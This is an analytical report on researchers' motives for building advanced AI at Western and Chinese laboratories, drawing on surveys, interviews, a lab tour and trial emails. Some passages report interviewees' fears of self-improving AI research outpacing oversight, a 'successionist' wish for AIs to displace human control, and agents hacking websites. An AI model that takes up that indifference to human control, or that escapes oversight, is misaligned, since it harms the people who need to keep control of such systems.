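UCL's figure of 3% for existential risk comes from a question that allowed only one main worry, so a researcher who gave extinction a 10% chance could still have answered "jobs". The figure also depends on how the team drew its categories, because alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) were counted separately. Together, the four categories cover at most about 10% of the answers, which is about the same share as malicious use alone. The total is lower if some answers fell into more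 than one category.

The two surveys' results are more alike than their organisers' views. In both, more researchers worry about misinformation than about loss of control. When AI Impacts asked how concerning various scenarios were, 83% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, and 46% did so about a powerful AI with badly set goals, Portfolio reports. The open question shows what is on researchers' minds, while the probability question shows how much risk they will concede when asked. Someone who would concede a 10% risk but seldom thinks about it may feel little need to justify their work.

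Researchers' views about what makes AI dangerous also affect whether they see a reason to stop. Nearly a quarter of the written answers to UCL's survey mentioned malicious, mistaken or excessive use. Researchers who think the danger lies in how AI is used can keep improving the technology and leave the problem to users and regulators. However, two-thirds of respondents agreed that those who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects, so most would not pass all the blame to users.

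### Inevitability

In UCL's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). Believing that AGI is inevitable may make rapid development seem harmless, because waiting would achieve nothing. Enthusiasm for the technology could equally make AGI seem inevitable, or confidence in recent progress could produce both the enthusiasm and the belief in inevitability.

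The question did not define AGI or set a date. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2300 could both agree that it is inevitable, but only the first has reason to worry about which company builds it. Forecasts with dates are therefore more informative. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. AI Impacts also asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, and the answer was 2098. The two questions sound similar, so the 56-year gap is a reason not to rely on either date.

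In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers who believe this have little reason to fear that a careless rival will reach AGI first by building a larger model. By October 2026, 22.3% of Cybernews' respondents thought that AGI already existed, and only 3.9% thought that it could not be achieved. However, 52.4% still thought that it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

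Believing that AGI is inevitable is not enough to justify "better us than others". That argument depends on *q*, the chance in the first section's formula that others build AGI anyway. A researcher could be certain that somebody will build AGI this century but also think that their own company's withdrawal would delay it by five years, giving safety researchers useful time. Another could reject the word "inevitable" but put *q* at 90%. The 51% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many researchers accept the race argument. The argument also assumes that one's own company would build AGI more safely than its rivals, and none of the surveys asked respondents whether they believed this about their employer.

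Only 0.2% of the answers to UCL's open question, or about seven people, concerned international competition or conflict. This is weak evidence that racing was not researchers' main concern in 2024. Respondents could believe in a race without naming it as their greatest worry, and a mostly academic sample is poorly suited to studying rivalry between companies.

### From industry to frontier laboratories

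Some of the surveys allow a comparison between researchers in industry and those elsewhere, mostly at universities. The differences are small:

| Survey and question | Industry | Mostly or wholly academic |
|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues: existential risk is the main worry | about 3% | about 3% |
| Same survey: hype is the main worry | 7% | 4% |
| Same survey: jobs are the main worry | 9% | 7% |
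| Same survey: AI companies should need creators' permission to train on their work | 43% | 47% |
| Field: catastrophic risks are overstated (agreement from 1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.27 |
| Same survey: technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 |
| Same survey: safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 |

The figure for existential risk comes from *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, in which Karanam sorted most of the UCL answers and found the same share in both groups. UCL's industry researchers were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace found a median risk of at least 5% in both industry and academia.

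Field's industry group looks slightly less worried than the academics on two of the three questions. But the group had at most 18 people, judging by the percentages, and the averages fit a group of 14, so differences this small could easily be chance. The industry group was the least inclined to think that safety work wastes time.

Industry researchers think like academics in these surveys, but that doesn't show that frontier staff do too. "Industry" includes anyone who publishes AI research at a bank, a carmaker or a small software firm, and none of the surveys reports results for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind separately. The AI Impacts team thinks its latest survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies.

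The share of staff who consider AGI inevitable is probably higher than 51% at frontier companies, though nobody has measured it. A company that aims to build AGI by scaling up current methods will mostly attract people who think this can work, and those who stay see each new model before anyone else. Field's industry respondents averaged only 2.29 out of 5 on whether existing methods can produce AGI, and it would be strange if most of a frontier laboratory's research staff were that doubtful.

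The difference on risk is harder to predict. People who think the technology is too dangerous may refuse to join or may leave, which would make the remaining staff less worried than average. But the laboratories also employ many people who joined because of the danger, and people who think AGI could come soon have more reason to fear it. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the researchers closest to a technology tend to be the least certain about it. They compared AI researchers with the public and with prominent voices in the debate, so they did not test whether researchers at frontier laboratories are less certain than those at universities.

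## Interviews with researchers at Western frontier laboratories

The large surveys did not single out frontier staff, but a few interviewers have spoken to them. Jasmine Sun asked researchers at frontier companies why they build a technology whose effects worry them. A team led by Severin Field asked 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former frontier staff, about the prospect of AI automating AI research. Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Sun's accounts are the most informative about motives, but nobody else can check them.

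### Sun's off-the-record conversations

Sun told the academic Rory Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass* that she spent four years at the newsletter company Substack, mostly as a product manager, and that many of her friends work in technology and AI. As a personal project, she began interviewing researchers from frontier laboratories in sessions of about an hour. Some were friends, others acquaintances or strangers. She asked for their broad views on AI and how hopeful they were about it, and kept everything off the record. She described the results to 80,000 Hours but did not say how many people she had interviewed.

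She asked them what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old from a random American state, someone who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone, whether libertarian, leftist or uninterested in politics, said they had no idea. They expected few jobs to be left for such a person.

The question works well because researchers can answer it without defending themselves, so they have less reason to try to look good. It implies that the teenager has something to prepare for, which may have encouraged gloomy replies. Still, the answers suggest that these researchers see harm to ordinary people and have no remedy to offer.

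Sun then asked the researchers why they were doing the work and whether it felt dissonant. The most common answer was probably the mission. They said a future without disease or wage labour would be worth the risk.

Anthropic employees who spoke with Sun were less confident than this answer suggests, according to her New York Times essay, *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass* (Sun, 2026). They insisted that good futures were possible, since otherwise they would not be building AI, but often seemed unsure whether such a future was likely or whether they personally were bringing it about. A person can reasonably work towards an unlikely outcome if it would be good enough. Doubting that one's own work makes the outcome likelier is more damaging, because the mission is then no reason to do this job instead of another.

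#### "If I don't do it, they will"

Sun also encountered widespread techno-determinism, which disturbed her more than the optimism did. The worried Anthropic researcher in her account reasons this way, staying because rivals would carry on without Anthropic.

Someone can believe that AGI is inevitable without wanting to be careful. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, also appeals to inevitability, but uses it to argue for speed. According to Sun's essay, its founders wrote that people can only choose between hastening the revolution themselves and waiting for others to start it. An Anthropic researcher who wants to make AI safer must also assume that their presence changes how the technology turns out.

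The inevitability argument is also easier to make for a company than for one employee. If a laboratory closed, its rivals would probably continue, but a laboratory that loses a researcher has to find someone equally good. Sun told 80,000 Hours that very few people can do this work, which is why companies pay so much to poach them. One resignation would therefore probably slow the employer a little, and several together might slow it considerably. Researchers who say their departure would change nothing have to explain why their employer pays so much to keep them. They could reply that delaying their employer only helps a less careful company, but that argument depends on their employer being safer than its rivals, not just on inevitability.

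#### A stake in the future

Sun says that money often comes last in the race argument. Researchers who have decided that AGI is coming and that it is better to take part reason that they may as well take their share of the proceeds, or "get my bag". It is hard to tell from this whether money is an afterthought or the main reason, since people may put the more respectable reason first.

Steven Adler, a former member of OpenAI's safety team, told Sun on the record that people feel there will be few opportunities to make money in the future. He said some may find it distasteful to earn it from a technology that companies say could kill everyone, but "many people are just cogs in the machine". Adler had already left OpenAI and was describing other people's motives. But his explanation could apply even to people who don't believe in a mission or approve of the product.

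#### Indifference to human control

A few people did not share the assumption that AI ought to serve humans. Sun calls their views "successionist-lite" because these people are indifferent to AIs taking over from humans or even prefer it. At a conference workshop, one man told her that everyone else there was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, while he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AIs were more deserving. Sun thinks others arrive at similar views simply because a world run by AIs is more interesting to think about.

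She heard these remarks in casual conversation with prominent people in the AI community, and she does not think the view is common inside the laboratories. Her examples therefore show that some influential people hold it, but not that it leads anyone to take a job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Working on AI might also lead researchers to this view. Most people who work on capabilities know the basic arguments about risk, and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the tension between this knowledge and their work creates a demand for ideas that relieve it. If it is good for AIs to replace humans, a researcher who helps them do so has nothing to feel guilty about. This is plausible, but Sun's anecdotes cannot test it because she does not say whether the men held these opinions before they began working on AI.

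### How literally to take the "permanent underclass"

The full version of the "permanent underclass" idea is that people have a limited time to build wealth before machines can replace all human labour, and after that everyone stays in the class they are in.

Sun told Truex that she does not think most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe this. In her newsletter post *notes on AI, labor, and China*, she wrote that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme version either. But the great majority of people she knows in the industry expect AI to increase inequality and make it harder to move up in society, unless something is done to prevent it.

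Sun still takes the idea seriously, because some young workers choose laboratory jobs to escape that fate. Her friend, a computer science PhD student at Berkeley, said that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to work at AI laboratories and had chosen dissertation topics to suit those employers. Sun has also seen independent writers and policy advocates leave for the laboratories.

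Sun told 80,000 Hours that too many people are moving to a few companies for an ordinary desire for money to be the whole explanation. She thinks the AI community has convinced people that they and their children will have no economic power unless they own part of a frontier company. Her examples do not establish this, because students also left universities early in previous technology booms, and today's laboratories offer very high pay and far more computing power than a university can. Showing that this fear also influences people's decisions would require comparing how often people with and without it accept similar offers.

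City Journal's *The Permanent Underclass Is Already Here* treats "permanent underclass" as an inside joke that came to express white-collar workers' anxiety about status. It quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observed that ordinary tech workers seemed to worry about being "just bourgeois well-off rather than future oligarch well-off". On his reading, they worry about ranking below the very rich and hardly at all about poverty.

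The two readings predict different behaviour. People who fear poverty should feel safer once they have saved a few million dollars, and some would then be free to leave. People who fear being outranked might never have enough, because their colleagues' shares rise as fast as their own. Both groups could make the same joke. Sun thinks such jokes let people say things that feel inappropriate to say seriously, and an ordinary wish to be rich may be one of them.

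The fear may also keep people at their employers after they join. According to Sun's essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that it may be feasible to pay human employees long after they stop providing economic value in the traditional sense, and that the company was considering options for its own staff. An employee who took this seriously would see the job as protection against the disruption their work helps to cause.

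### Private and public answers

Sun spent two and a half months on the essay, drawing on private conversations and interviews with more than 50 technical researchers, economists and people in policy. She wrote that her industry sources were generally much more worried about jobs in private, but suddenly became optimistic once she turned on the microphone.

Sun told Truex that people at laboratories and investment firms also urged her to report on the danger facing young workers, because their employers restricted what they could say. Current employees therefore probably understate in public how worried they are about jobs. Private statements can be slanted too, because a source who wants Sun to publish a warning has a reason to sound alarmed.

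Sun also uses timing to judge whether the chief executives are sincere. She notes that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI toned down their talk of job losses as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. She infers that the earlier warnings were not marketing, because they became less frequent just when the companies most needed to be liked. However, she told 80,000 Hours that in their early years the laboratories aimed their messages at technical recruits and private investors. Dramatic predictions may have appealed to those audiences but put off the public, in which case the change of tone is consistent with marketing as well as sincerity.

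The hour-long conversations have weaknesses even if everyone spoke candidly. Sun reports that "most" people said one thing and "a lot" said another, but readers cannot turn these words into percentages. Without transcripts, they also cannot check whether she prompted an answer or which of several reasons a person gave first. Her access depends partly on friendship, so people who avoid journalists or move in other circles are probably missing.

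Sun's question about dissonance may also have shaped the answers. Someone who has just described mass unemployment and is then asked "Why are you doing this?" will look for a reason that justifies the harm, such as a wonderful future or a more dangerous rival. Enjoying the problem would not justify it, even if that is what motivates the researcher day to day. The small part curiosity plays in Sun's accounts is therefore weak evidence that it matters little in the work.

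### Twenty-five researchers on automating AI research

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) chose a narrower subject and used a more formal method. Their interviews, held in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered AI that can do a meaningful part of the work of developing frontier models. Such systems could help design better successors, which would do the same in turn. If this process became self-sustaining and each round went faster than the last, the result would be what they call an intelligence explosion.

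The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier laboratories, four had previously worked at one, and nine were at universities. The rest worked at other companies and non-profits. Participants' current or former employers included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Seven of the 25 had written papers that the team found by searching for terms such as "intelligence explosion". Eight had taken part in academic workshops on related subjects, such as self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study. Field and colleagues looked for people who disagreed, but almost everyone they approached had some connection to the topic.

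#### The missing answers about motives

The first question in the interview was "What brought you to work on [your research]? What is your motivation?" Field and colleagues do not report the answers. Their analysis covers the technology, its risks, how companies would use it and what governments might do. They told participants that they would delete the anonymised transcripts once the research was complete, so the answers may no longer exist. The study does offer indirect evidence about motivation, from what participants said about risks and companies.

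#### A risk that companies are pursuing

Of the 25 participants, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse by speeding up progress. In 17 interviews, participants feared that regulators and the public would not be able to keep up.

Some of the same employers are trying to bring this about. Field and colleagues cite Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the company plans to build automated researchers that improve AI further. This makes the puzzle sharper than a general worry about AI would, because the company plans to build the technology that these participants fear. However, the team does not report how many of the worried participants were working on it. The team also chose participants for their connection to the subject and asked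 them directly about its risks, so the figure of 20 should not be applied to frontier researchers in general.

In six interviews, people raised the possibility that humans, including researchers themselves, would lose their jobs or their relevance. A researcher who mainly loves doing research has a selfish reason to delay this, but one who mainly wants money may prefer to work harder while their skills are still scarce. Field's participants did not say how this possibility affected their own plans.

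#### Why companies would keep going

Participants said more about companies' reasons than about their own. The interviewers asked whether a laboratory with AI that could speed up research would release it or keep it. In 12 interviews, participants said the laboratory would keep the system to preserve its lead, and in 10 they mentioned financial pressure to sell access. A start-up founder argued that many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors that revenue is growing.

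These remarks describe a race and a need for money that the company faces, rather than motives of individual researchers. A company may have to satisfy its investors even if few of its scientists care about the share price. Researchers who are calm about competition can also work faster because their managers are worried about it.

The interviewers also asked about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if a company crossed them. Participants were divided. One frontier researcher said that banning future progress might do harm, and a former one worried that an early limit would hold back useful development. Another frontier researcher thought that verifying compliance would be a nightmare. The first two objections fit a belief in AI's benefits. The third could support the race argument, because someone who thinks nobody can verify a halt will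 expect rivals to cheat. But all three are opinions about policy, and a person could hold any of them without it being a reason they build AI.

#### Laboratories and universities

The clearest divide was between researchers at frontier laboratories and those at universities. Most frontier researchers thought that steady improvements would lead to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

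All participants at frontier companies said they regularly discussed these scenarios at work. One said leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said even colleagues who did not believe in AGI joined in. By contrast, a PhD student said that someone who brought up an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

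The laboratories discuss the danger openly, which counts against the idea that their researchers carry on because nobody around them mentions it. This openness may even make the work easier to live with. Researchers who hear the chief executive discuss a risk may feel that responsible people are dealing with it and return to improving the model, though the interviews do not test this.

Participants offered several explanations for the divide. One former frontier researcher pointed to watching models overcome one supposed limit after another. Others said the strongest believers leave universities for the laboratories. More sceptical participants said that laboratories depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

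Researchers who were strong believers before they joined may have taken the job partly because of that belief, while those who became believers after they arrived must have been attracted by something else. Both probably happen, but interviewing each person only once cannot distinguish the two. Interviewers would need to talk to researchers before they joined and again a year or two later.

The numbers warrant some caution. Severin Field devised the categories alone after doing the interviews, so the team could not measure whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. For some questions, the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify each person's position from the transcripts. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of the 25 expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use, but in the results they put it at half of the 20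 people with a clear answer. The higher figure may include people who gave a mixed answer, but the team does not explain the difference.

### Gates's interviews in 2022

Vael Gates asked whether researchers would change what they worked on. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, 92 of them chosen from submissions to two leading conferences. They discussed when AGI might arrive and whether highly intelligent systems might fail to do what their designers intended or resist being switched off. Gates also asked some of them whether they would be interested in working on AI alignment.

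Of the 55 people who answered this last question, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research problem or better incentives. Those who were not interested often said the problem was not theirs to solve, because they had other interests, skills or priorities. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems. The true share of interested researchers was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments about risk.

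Five or six months later, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. They had spent an hour with a friendly interviewer and may have exaggerated both effects. Even if the figures are accurate, they suggest that researchers' beliefs about risk are easier to change than their work. In 2022, many respondents also thought that companies, governments or other scientists would deal with the danger, which left them free to continue with familiar work.

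### Reasons that recur

The three projects differ so much in method that agreement between them is more useful than any single percentage:

| | Sun | Field and colleagues | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | friends, acquaintances and strangers at frontier laboratories | publications, workshops and recommendations | mostly conference submissions |
| Number of people | not stated | 25 | 97 |
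| Confidentiality | off the record | anonymous, with a chance to review quotations | transcripts published |
| Coding | none | one person, with Claude for some questions | two people tagged common responses |
| Question about motives | why they do the work | what motivates them, with no answers reported | whether they would work on alignment, and why |

Competition is prominent in both recent projects. Sun's interviewees used it to justify their own work, while Field's participants used it to explain what companies do. Neither project reports whether anyone would stop if all the rival laboratories stopped too, so readers can't tell researchers who build AI only because of the race from those who mention the race but would build it anyway.

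Money also comes up in both accounts. The researchers in Sun's account wanted a stake for themselves, while Field's participants described companies that depend on investors. Hopes for the future are central to Sun's account but minor in Field's, where a few people warned that strict limits could block real benefits. This difference is unsurprising, since most of Field's reported questions were about speed and danger.

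Interest in a particular kind of research is clearest in Gates's interviews, where people explained why they would not switch to alignment. They could say that their interests and skills lay elsewhere because they were not defending a decision to build something dangerous. Many frontier researchers may stay in capabilities work for the same reason, but they had little cause to mention it when answering Sun's question.

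No one in these accounts says they build AI for prestige, but few people would admit to that in an interview. The academics' fear of being called crackpots shows that reputation affects at least what researchers are willing to discuss.

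## What is known about researchers' motives in Chinese laboratories

An international AI project that included China would employ researchers from Beijing and Hangzhou as well as San Francisco, and their motives may differ. Outsiders know much less about the motives of the Chinese researchers. There appears to be no published survey of motives at either Chinese or Western laboratories, and most of the recent first-hand accounts from China come from a single group tour in spring 2026. The other main sources are a few statements by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and an interview with a former ByteDance researcher.

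### A nine-day tour

At the end of April 2026, a group of AI writers and researchers, mostly American and British, spent nine days visiting laboratories in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. One of them, Nathan Lambert, builds language models at the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. He described the trip in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. After a stop at Alibaba's Beijing campus, he visited six organisations in 36 hours: Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Meituan, Xiaomi, 01.ai and Tsinghua University.

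Lambert got the impression that the researchers saw their role as building the best model. Far fewer of them than in America had developed opinions about AI's economic effects or long-term social risks, or wanted to influence them. Such questions seemed to puzzle even researchers who spoke excellent English. Many also treated questions about the business side as somebody else's problem.

A large proportion of the core contributors at every laboratory were students. Kevin Xu, who was on the same tour, wrote in Interconnected (2026) that many were PhD students on one- or two-year internships, with full access to data and computing power. Their supervisors let them go because no university has enough computing power to test their ideas. These students therefore have a practical reason to work at a laboratory, whatever they think about AGI.

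Lambert also saw less interest in personal stardom than in the United States. Chinese researchers seemed more willing to do unglamorous work that improves the final model, whereas American scientists get ahead by speaking up for their own contributions. He gives two examples of the damage this does in America, both of which he describes as rumours. One is that internal politics brought down the team behind Llama, Meta's family of models. The other is that laboratories have sometimes had to pay off a top researcher who kept complaining that the final model left out their idea.

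Chinese researchers' modesty in front of visitors is weak evidence that they do not care about status. In *america against china against america* (2025), an essay about an earlier trip, Jasmine Sun mentions a Chinese saying that people fear fame as pigs fear getting fat. Her main example of someone the state punished for standing out is the entrepreneur Jack Ma. Social desirability bias may therefore lead a Chinese researcher to hide ambition that an American would state openly.

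The visitors did see signs that the laboratories want recognition. Wang, another member of the tour, writes in *Mandate of AI* (2026) that most of the laboratories showed the group screenshots of Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang or other well-known figures praising a Chinese model. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* quotes a Moonshot researcher as saying that without open source, meaning the free release of models and techniques, "no-one knows who we are". Both suggest a wish for esteem from foreign peers, at least for the laboratory.

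The strongest challenge to Lambert's picture came from a commenter on Interconnects who claimed to work at one of the laboratories he named. The commenter wrote that tribalism between Chinese laboratories is real, though probably less dramatic than at some American ones, and suggested that people did not want to show it to a visitor. Nobody can check the commenter's identity, but there are other reasons to think that the visitors were given a flattering picture. The Lingua Sinica account, whose writer was also on the tour, warns that sources at each laboratory were trying to make a good impression. The Beijing News quoted an unnamed person who had met the group as calling the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

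The members of the tour agree on a great deal, but their accounts are not independent because they often attended the same meetings. They usually spoke to only a few people at each company.

### "AI can replace me"

When the visitors asked what AGI meant, researchers at several laboratories gave almost the same answer, that AGI is when AI can replace them. Xu heard no worry in their tone. He thought they were fascinated by the possibility of a machine more capable than its maker. If he was right, their answer was a sign of curiosity.

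Afra Wang heard the same sentence and took it as caution. She was the only member of the group who had grown up in China, and in *Mandate of AI* she calls the answer "the wisdom of what not to say". She argues that the safest future to describe in front of Westerners who might write everything down is one's own redundancy. Even a cheerful, consistent answer may therefore reveal little about motives. But not everyone avoided social questions. One Moonshot researcher who defined AGI in a similar way told Lingua Sinica's writer that he worried more about AI's effect on the job market than about existential risk.

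Lambert first attributed the researchers' reticence to their "extreme humility". In a correction dated 7 May, he wrote that humility can play a part, but that the researchers also grew up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change.

Wang thinks that temperament has little to do with it. In her account, the Chinese state decides what the future should look like, the state and the academics it funds are responsible for questions about jobs, inequality and human meaning, and companies are expected to build. Xu's explanation is similar. The researchers he met believed that AI should not do bad things, but thought the government should and could make sure of it. He adds that ordinary researchers have little reason to spend time on their worries because the Chinese political system gives them few ways to act on them.

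Researchers who say little about the risks may be hiding their worries or may really have left the subject to the government, and a short visit cannot show which. If they are hiding worries, they face the same conflict as worried researchers in San Francisco and must have some justification that the visitors did not hear. If they trust the government to handle the risks, they have much less to justify, and an interesting problem may be reason enough to do the work.

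The researchers did take some dangers seriously. One developer told the group that his team's main challenge was stopping its AI agents from hacking websites, and that it had drawn on the work of METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. But technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" and said that their shortage of computing power left little need to study the dangers of superintelligence. This argument would no longer apply to a laboratory that caught up with the United States, which was about seven months ahead according to a rough estimate by Epoch AI that Wang cites.

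Sun, who was also on the 2026 tour, told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese attitude to AI was "techno-determinist pragmatism". She found the same techno-determinism as in Silicon Valley, but with more resignation. In her account, people see no choice but to go along with AI because the government strongly supports it, protest is dangerous and jobs are scarce. Sun had spoken to ordinary citizens as well as people in the industry, and several of her examples come from her own relatives, so the phrase describes a national mood better than it describes laboratory staff. For researchers who share this mood, the government's support would be enough to make the technology seem inevitable, and they would not need to point to a rival.

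### Rivals at home and abroad

Lambert writes that the geopolitical contest Americans talk about has not affected Chinese researchers personally. Wang agrees that people in Chinese AI do not think about a race with the United States, and says that almost no one in the laboratories thinks they are nearly equal to Silicon Valley.

In August 2025, by contrast, a researcher at a Chinese laboratory told Sun and her friends over lunch in Shenzhen, "We don't think about risks at all." From this and later conversations, Sun concluded that US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, only strengthened the patriotic drive of Chinese technologists. She quotes a remark that China feels bullied and that nobody can slow it down now, but says such talk might be for show.

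The two accounts may be compatible. People can resent American restrictions without treating AGI as a contest between countries, and they may express that resentment more freely over lunch than on an official visit. No researcher quoted in any of these accounts makes the "better us than others" argument in the form common at Anthropic. None says that AGI would be more dangerous in American hands, or that this is why they work on it.

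Rivalry within China is easier to find. Lambert reports that all the laboratories fear ByteDance, whose chatbot Doubao is very popular. Another reader of Interconnects, who visited three Chinese cities in late 2025, wrote that most of the entrepreneurs they met named other Chinese start-ups as their main competitors.

### Liang Wenfeng on curiosity, recognition and money

Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models, before founding DeepSeek in 2023. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reports that by early 2025 he had given only two interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves. In the first, translated as Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said he had set up a separate company because its models were not directly related to finance, which counts against the theory that he wanted them mainly for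 trading.

The second interview, from July 2024, is the fullest statement of Liang's motives. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* provides an annotated translation, with the original Chinese for some phrases. Liang says that innovation needs curiosity and a desire to create as well as business reasons. He hires for passion and curiosity, and says that his staff often care more about doing research than making money. One example of the freedom his researchers have is a young researcher's idea for an alternative to the standard attention mechanism (the part of a language model that relates words to one another), which led to months of work by a dedicated team. The design greatly reduced the memory the model needed.

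Liang evidently thinks that curious people also care about rewards. He says that technical people get a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work, and that contributing to open source earns the company respect. He also argues that attitudes in China will change once people devoted to difficult innovation can achieve "fame and fortune".

He says that money has never been DeepSeek's problem, and that the real problem is the ban on advanced chips. He was talking about the company's funding, and as the owner of a successful hedge fund he can say this more easily than most founders. He criticises China's technology industry for spending thirty years making money while neglecting innovation, and wants the country to contribute to the world's technology instead of free-riding. This is a national mission, but it does not require any other country to lose.

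Translation is a minor problem here, because Fortune (2025) quotes another English version of the interview that agrees on Liang's main point, that he wanted to advance the technical frontier and not make a quick profit. A bigger problem is that he was speaking as an employer. When the interviewer asked how DeepSeek could recruit the best people without publicity, he said that the hardest problems attract them, so his answer was partly an advertisement.

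ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* summarises leaked minutes, circulated in July 2026, of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors. Liang called AGI the company's "main quest", though its dangers did not come up at the meeting. He said that management tries to limit required tasks to half of employees' working time so that they can spend the rest on their own research. He described his staff as regular people and did not want anyone to glorify individual researchers. The phrase "historic mission" came up when he discussed China's dependence on foreign chips.

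These themes match what he told Waves two years earlier, which suggests that he means what he says. His reported fury about the leak supports this, although he was addressing investors. ChinaTalk finds it hard to doubt his conviction because he has put so much of his own wealth into the project. But that investment has also made him richer than Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, so it fits a financial motive too.

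Fortune (2025) reports a business partner's account, given to the Financial Times, of Liang before he had that wealth from AI. The partner said Liang used to talk about building a cluster of 10,000 chips to train his own models but could not explain his vision, except to say that it would change the game. If Liang had invented a mission to impress investors, he would probably have explained it better. Still, the partner told this story after DeepSeek had become famous, and the founder's motives may be quite unlike those of the students he hires.

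### Pay, poaching and returnees

AI engineers in China earn an average of about 402,000 yuan ($57,000) a year, far below American salaries, according to Fortune (2026). This average is a poor guide to pay at the leading laboratories, since DeepSeek pays on the same scale as ByteDance. It is also not evidence that Chinese researchers care less about money than Americans do.

Researchers told Lambert that competition for talent was very similar in China and the United States. People often change employers, and many go wherever the mood seems best. DeepSeek was said to be an exception. In August 2025, Sun heard that no full-time employee had left since January, supposedly because of higher salaries, loyalty and Premier Li Qiang's rumoured ban on poaching. If the rumour was true, DeepSeek's staff did not stay entirely by choice, so their staying reveals less about what they value.

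The evidence on returnees is mixed. Fortune reports that many researchers trained abroad are coming home, and Liang said that everyone on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model was local. But a founder told Wang that the best people were still leaving China, and the researcher whom Sun met in Shenzhen said that a top American laboratory remained the most desirable place to work. None of them gave figures, so it is impossible to tell whether more researchers are returning or leaving.

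Zhang Chi, a returnee, explains his choices under his own name in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. He took a PhD at the University of California, Los Angeles, moved back to Beijing and joined ByteDance in 2025. His team was building a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and he thought the company wanted a good result mainly for publicity. He felt an unspoken pressure to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, because a poor result could affect his evaluation.

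After the model reached a silver-medal score that summer, Zhang's team had to spend more time improving the company's main models. He found this work less like research and "a little boring". He left after a year for a post at Peking University because he wanted to do more research. The move is hard to explain by higher pay, although an academic post can also bring prestige.

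## What founders and leading scientists said in emails, journals and testimony

The leaked minutes of Liang's meeting with investors are a rare private record from a Chinese laboratory. Much more is available from American laboratories, mainly because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, claiming they had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. The trial in spring 2026 revealed emails, diary entries and text messages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

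### What private records add

Private messages sometimes contain a reason that the writer left out in public. In its first months, OpenAI promoted open research as a way to spread the benefits of AI. In January 2016 someone emailed Musk to object that openness might make AI more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the group's leading scientist, told his colleagues that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".

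Brockman had been similarly frank six weeks earlier. He wrote to Musk that he wanted people in the field to talk about humanity winning rather than one company, and added in brackets that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Both men may have believed in the mission completely, but their messages show that they also knew it was useful.

The founders wrote many of these messages to Musk, who was providing most of their funding, and they could only guess at their employees' motives. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman emailed Musk that he thought the staff were "all motivated by the mission here". In the same email, he proposed raising their pay because he had heard that DeepMind was about to make them large counteroffers.

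### "Better us than others", from DeepMind to xAI

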